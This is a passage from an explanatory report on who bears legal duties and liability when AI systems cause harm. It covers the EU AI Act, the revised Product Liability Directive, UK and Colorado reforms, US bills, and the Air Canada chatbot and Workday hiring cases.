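| Colorado: deployer | Notices and records | No | Human review after a bad outcome | No | January 2027 |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws: downstream firms | No | No | No | No | 2026 and 2027 |
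| AI LEAD Act: deployer | No | No | No | If it modifies or misuses the system | Bill |
| Model bill: reseller or deployer | No | No | No | If its conduct helped cause the harm | Proposal |

Only one row has a "yes" for checking the system, and it covers firms that build a product, rebrand it or change it substantially.

### Resellers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties on resellers apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. An AI scribe that only transcribes speech probably falls into neither group, in which case its reseller has no duties under these rules.

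An importer is the firm that first brings a non-European system into the EU. *Article 23* of the EU AI Act requires it to verify that the provider has carried out the required assessment, drawn up the technical documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. For ten years, the importer must also keep the certificate, the instructions and the provider's declaration that the system meets EU rules. *Article 24* requires a distributor, which sells the system on, to verify that the system carries the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and comes with the declaration and the instructions.

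Neither firm has to run the system. A distributor must stop selling a system if it has reason to believe, "on the basis of the information in its possession", that the system breaks the rules. If the distributor has already sold the system, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that another responsible firm does.

That wording doesn't oblige the distributor to look for information, so, like the Illinois innocent-seller law, it may reward a seller that runs no tests. But complaints to a help desk also count as information. If 15 doctors tell a records supplier that a high-risk scribe has dropped allergies from their notes, the supplier has a reason to act even though it never tested the scribe. This is probably the most useful part of the rule for resellers, since they already receive customer complaints.

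None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

### How a reseller becomes the provider

The Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a system, which for a scribe is normally the integrator. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it before sale against measures chosen in advance, and follow its performance afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a distributor, importer or deployer takes over these duties:

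- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system. A records supplier that sells another firm's scribe under its own brand would be an example, although the two firms can agree to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer might do this by having a general chatbot rank job applicants.

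The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Since the 2026 amendments, it must disclose known limitations and failure modes to the new provider, allow targeted technical access for testing, and supply enough documentation to assess compliance. Any of these would also help an integrator that has only ordinary API access.

However, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can presumably do that with a sentence in its terms of use. An employer that ignored that sentence would take on all the duties of a provider without any right to the information it needed to meet them. This exception may protect applicants somewhat by discouraging the employer from making such a change, but if developers use it routinely, few downstream firms will receive the promised help.

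Under a separate rule, an integrator that builds a high-risk system from other firms' parts must agree in writing with each supplier on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that negotiators extended these cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and made breaches punishable. Suppliers of free, open-source parts are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights. The duties seem hard to apply when a developer doesn't know who has downloaded its model.

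The threshold for a substantial change is also unclear. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). AI systems change so often that, depending on the threshold, who counts as a product's provider could change from one month to the next.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An app builder breaks the ban if its app is meant to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the app lacks reasonable safeguards. This gives app builders a strong reason to test their apps, since they can hardly know otherwise whether the result is reproducible. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting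 it into service and using it, so an app store that only lists someone else's "nudify" app seems to fall outside it, though the store may have duties under other EU laws.

### What the developer must tell the integrator

Since 2 August 2025, the European Commission's *Article 53* has required developers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and lets integrators meet their own legal duties.

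artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information a developer must give integrators: the tasks the model is for, its architecture and size, its licence, the format of its inputs and outputs, and where its training and test data came from. The list does not include test results. The developer must record its evaluation results for the AI Office and national authorities, which can request them. An integrator could argue that it needs test results to understand a model's limitations well, and the general wording of Article 53 gives that argument some support. Developers may also withhold trade secrets. The developer of a free and open-source model owes integrators no documentation under this article unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

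An integrator that fine-tunes a model can become a model provider, with its own documentation duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the test as whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as the original model did.

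For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Fine-tuning on a few thousand consultations uses a tiny fraction of that, so almost every integrator stays below the threshold. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger here, because a firm can weaken a model's refusals with very little training.

### Deployers must watch

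The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the system's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system runs. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, they must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

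These duties suit a hospital well, but they are weaker where the hospital depends on others. It must base its monitoring on the provider's instructions, and if those never mention allergies, they won't lead anyone to check whether any are missing. The integrator may also hold the logs, and the Act does not require the hospital to obtain them.

Some deployers must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using a system. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, says this duty covers public authorities and organisations that use high-risk systems to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The Article 27 assessment describes who could be harmed and what the deployer will do about it, but does not involve testing. The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to produce a questionnaire template, including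 through an automated tool, and let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. A good template would help a small town council ask sensible questions, but people could also complete it without looking at the system, as some vendors did with the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

### Who pays under the EU's new liability rules

The AI Act punishes firms that break its rules but gives an injured patient no compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, does that. It makes software, including AI systems, a product, and imposes strict liability for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Article 8 puts the firms in an order:

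1. The manufacturer is liable, and a firm that sells the product under its own name counts as one. The maker of a defective component is liable too, if the manufacturer had it built in and it made the product defective. A language model inside a scribe can be such a component.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable as well.
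3. If neither exists, liability passes to the fulfilment provider, a company that does jobs such as storing, packing and sending out the goods.
4. If the injured person cannot identify any of these firms in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. The distributor is liable if it fails to do so within a month.
5. An online platform is in the same position as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, was providing the product.

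Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer.

A distributor can therefore avoid liability by keeping good records of its suppliers, which gives it no reason to test a scribe. Avoiding liability is harder for a seller in Illinois, where the injured person can bring the seller back into the case if the manufacturer cannot pay. Under the directive, naming the supplier is enough even if the supplier is bankrupt, although member states may set up a fund for victims who cannot recover from anyone.

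It gives an integrator a much better reason, because the integrator is the manufacturer. The integrator cannot avoid liability by showing that the scribe was sound on the day of sale if a later update under its control caused the defect, and a contract cannot limit what it owes the patient. To help the patient prove her case, a court can order the integrator to disclose what it knows, and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect is likely.

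A hospital that only uses the scribe is not on the list. The patient would have to sue it under national law and usually prove negligence, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The directive also doesn't treat purely financial loss or discrimination as damage, so it wouldn't help a bank customer who got wrong advice from a chatbot or a job applicant unfairly rejected by software.

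The directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that this corrects the original text, which gave a date one day later. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, but in June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. But a patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so her rights may depend for a while on which country she lives in.

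### Proposals in the UK

A British retailer can already avoid liability for a defective product in much the same way as an EU distributor. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, it is liable if the injured person asks it to identify the producer, the importer or its own supplier and it fails to do so within a reasonable time. Lawyers disagree about whether software on its own is a product under that Act.

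On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in *Product liability* that software and AI systems should count as products however they reach the customer. The proposals would also add fulfilment providers, online marketplaces and the UK representatives of foreign makers to the firms that can be liable, and would let courts presume a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. They are provisional. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow late that year, so Parliament is unlikely to change the law before 2028.

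Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland has to apply the EU directive by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Product Liability reform* points out that the Law Commission's terms of reference omit this requirement. A patient in Belfast could soon have a claim over a faulty AI scribe that a patient in Leeds would not have.

The government has also consulted on product safety law, which applies before anyone gets hurt. *Tightening the Net* (Sheridan, 2026) describes separate duties for producers, for every later supplier in the chain, and for online marketplaces. The law firm Wiggin quotes the aim that firms should "proactively prevent the supply of dangerous products" in ways suited to their role. Of the British proposals, this comes closest to requiring a shop to vet an AI toy. Its effect will depend largely on what "proactively" means for a shop that cannot test a language model.

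### Colorado asks for less than it planned

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI, which would have required deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan.

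Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and no longer requires deployers to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026), deployers must instead tell people before using a covered AI tool, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and offer human review, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

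This moves the checking to after the decision and leaves much of it to the person affected. An applicant who knows that software read her CV, and gets an explanation, has a better chance of spotting a mistake than most applicants do now. New York City's bias-audit law was less effective partly because few people knew they had anything to complain about. But one person can't tell from her own rejection that a tool rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. Finding that out requires comparing outcomes across applicants, and the new law drops the requirement that deployers do so.

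Colorado's new law also requires developers to tell deployers less. The repealed law required a developer to report known discrimination risks to deployers and the attorney general within 90 days of discovery. The new law replaced this and other duties with narrower ones, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Developers must still document their tools and keep records for three years. The new law also voids contracts that indemnify a firm for its own violations, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

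The law should take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

California, New York and Illinois instead regulate the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes a similar reporting duty with a 72-hour limit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws impose no duties on hospitals or resellers, but they can read the frameworks when choosing between products.

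### Two proposals about who should pay

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective AI systems. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally used it contrary to its intended purpose. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. A hospital that used an unmodified AI scribe as intended would not be liable under the bill, even if it had never checked the scribe first.

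The Future of Life Institute's model bill is stricter for everyone. It treats the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer, even after others adapt the model. The developer avoids liability only by proving that another firm changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompt-writing don't count as such changes. The EU's AI Act does nearly the opposite, releasing the original provider from that role once another firm rebrands the system or substantially modifies it.

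Resellers, cloud hosts, integrators and deployers would share the liability to the extent that their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count legally. Their liability would be *joint and several*, so the injured person could collect the full damages from any one of them. That firm could then recover the others' shares.

Take the earlier example of a $2 million judgment and a small scribe company that has $300,000 in assets. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the model's developer, 30% to the scribe company and 10% to the hospital.

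| Whom the patient collects from | Developer ends up paying | Scribe company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1.5 million | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Hospital | $1.2 million | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The patient gets the full $2 million either way. The scribe company can't pay $300,000 of its share, so whichever firm she collected from bears that shortfall unless state law spreads it among the others. She would probably choose the developer because it is the richest, but the bill doesn't require her to.

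The bill also bans indemnities in the developer's favour, so a developer could no longer make a small integrator cover its losses. The developer could still agree to cover the integrator's losses. If a developer failed to keep test results and logs for six years, a court could assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the developer.

NetChoice opposed Illinois's chatbot bill for treating AI systems as products and would presumably object to the model bill too. The model bill counts an AI model's harmful outputs as part of the product, whereas the judge in *Garcia* separated the ideas and expressions in a chatbot's words from the product. Companies would very likely argue that liability for what a chatbot writes violates their right to free speech.

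The objection about open weights is harder to answer. A developer that publishes its model's weights would remain the manufacturer if someone removed the safeguards and the developer should have known that publishing would make this possible. It can't recall the copies, so the only sure way to avoid that risk is not to publish. Supporters can reply that a developer should weigh this risk before publishing, but they would have to accept that some useful open models might never be released.

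Smaller firms instead object to the bill's definition of a distributor, which is broad enough to include a company that merely hosts a model or sells access to it. Such a company could face a claim for the whole judgment while it argued over whether its part in the harm was large enough to count. The bill partly addresses this by excluding firms whose role was very remote and requiring courts to consider what each firm could have known when they divide the damages. A reseller that never had the test results should end up with a small share, but it might spend a lot on lawyers first.

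### An airline and its chatbot

Courts have decided some disputes under older law. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site stated that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

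In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on that site. He added that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another.

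The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the result depended on whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so he did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. Even a little testing would have helped a lot in this case. For example, an employee could have asked the chatbot twenty questions about fares and compared its answers with the published policy.

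The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was very small. A case with more at stake would have to decide how to treat a deployer that had tested its chatbot properly and still missed the error.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor that supplies software to deployers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that he was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

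American laws against discrimination in hiring cover employers and their agents. Workday was not going to employ Mobley, so he had to show that it acted as an agent of employers that might have hired him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed this theory to proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that Workday's customers had given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited people for its customers.

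Lin was worried about a gap in the law. If a vendor deliberately built a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers bought it without knowing this, the employers would not have intended to discriminate. Unless the law reached the vendor, no one would be liable for the deliberate discrimination.

The case is ongoing, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In May 2025, Lin let Mobley represent other rejected applicants aged 40 or older who choose to join the age claim. His request to represent a wider class was still undecided some months later (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. Lin let the claims continue. In a later ruling,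 she threw out a new argument that Workday was itself an employer, because Mobley had added it without permission. She also held that California law can cover what Workday does in California even when the applicants live elsewhere (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

If courts uphold the agency theory, vendors of hiring software will have a strong reason to test for bias. They are well placed to do so because they can compare outcomes across all their customers, whereas an employer that fills ten jobs a year has too few applicants to notice a pattern. Employers would remain liable for their own hiring, so they would still have a reason to ask for the test results.

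The theory depends on the employer handing over the decision, which limits how far up the supply chain liability can extend. A vendor whose software only stores applications, or sorts them by rules the employer wrote, would have a good defence. So would a company that trained a general-purpose language model and sold access to a hiring vendor, because no employer had asked it to choose applicants.
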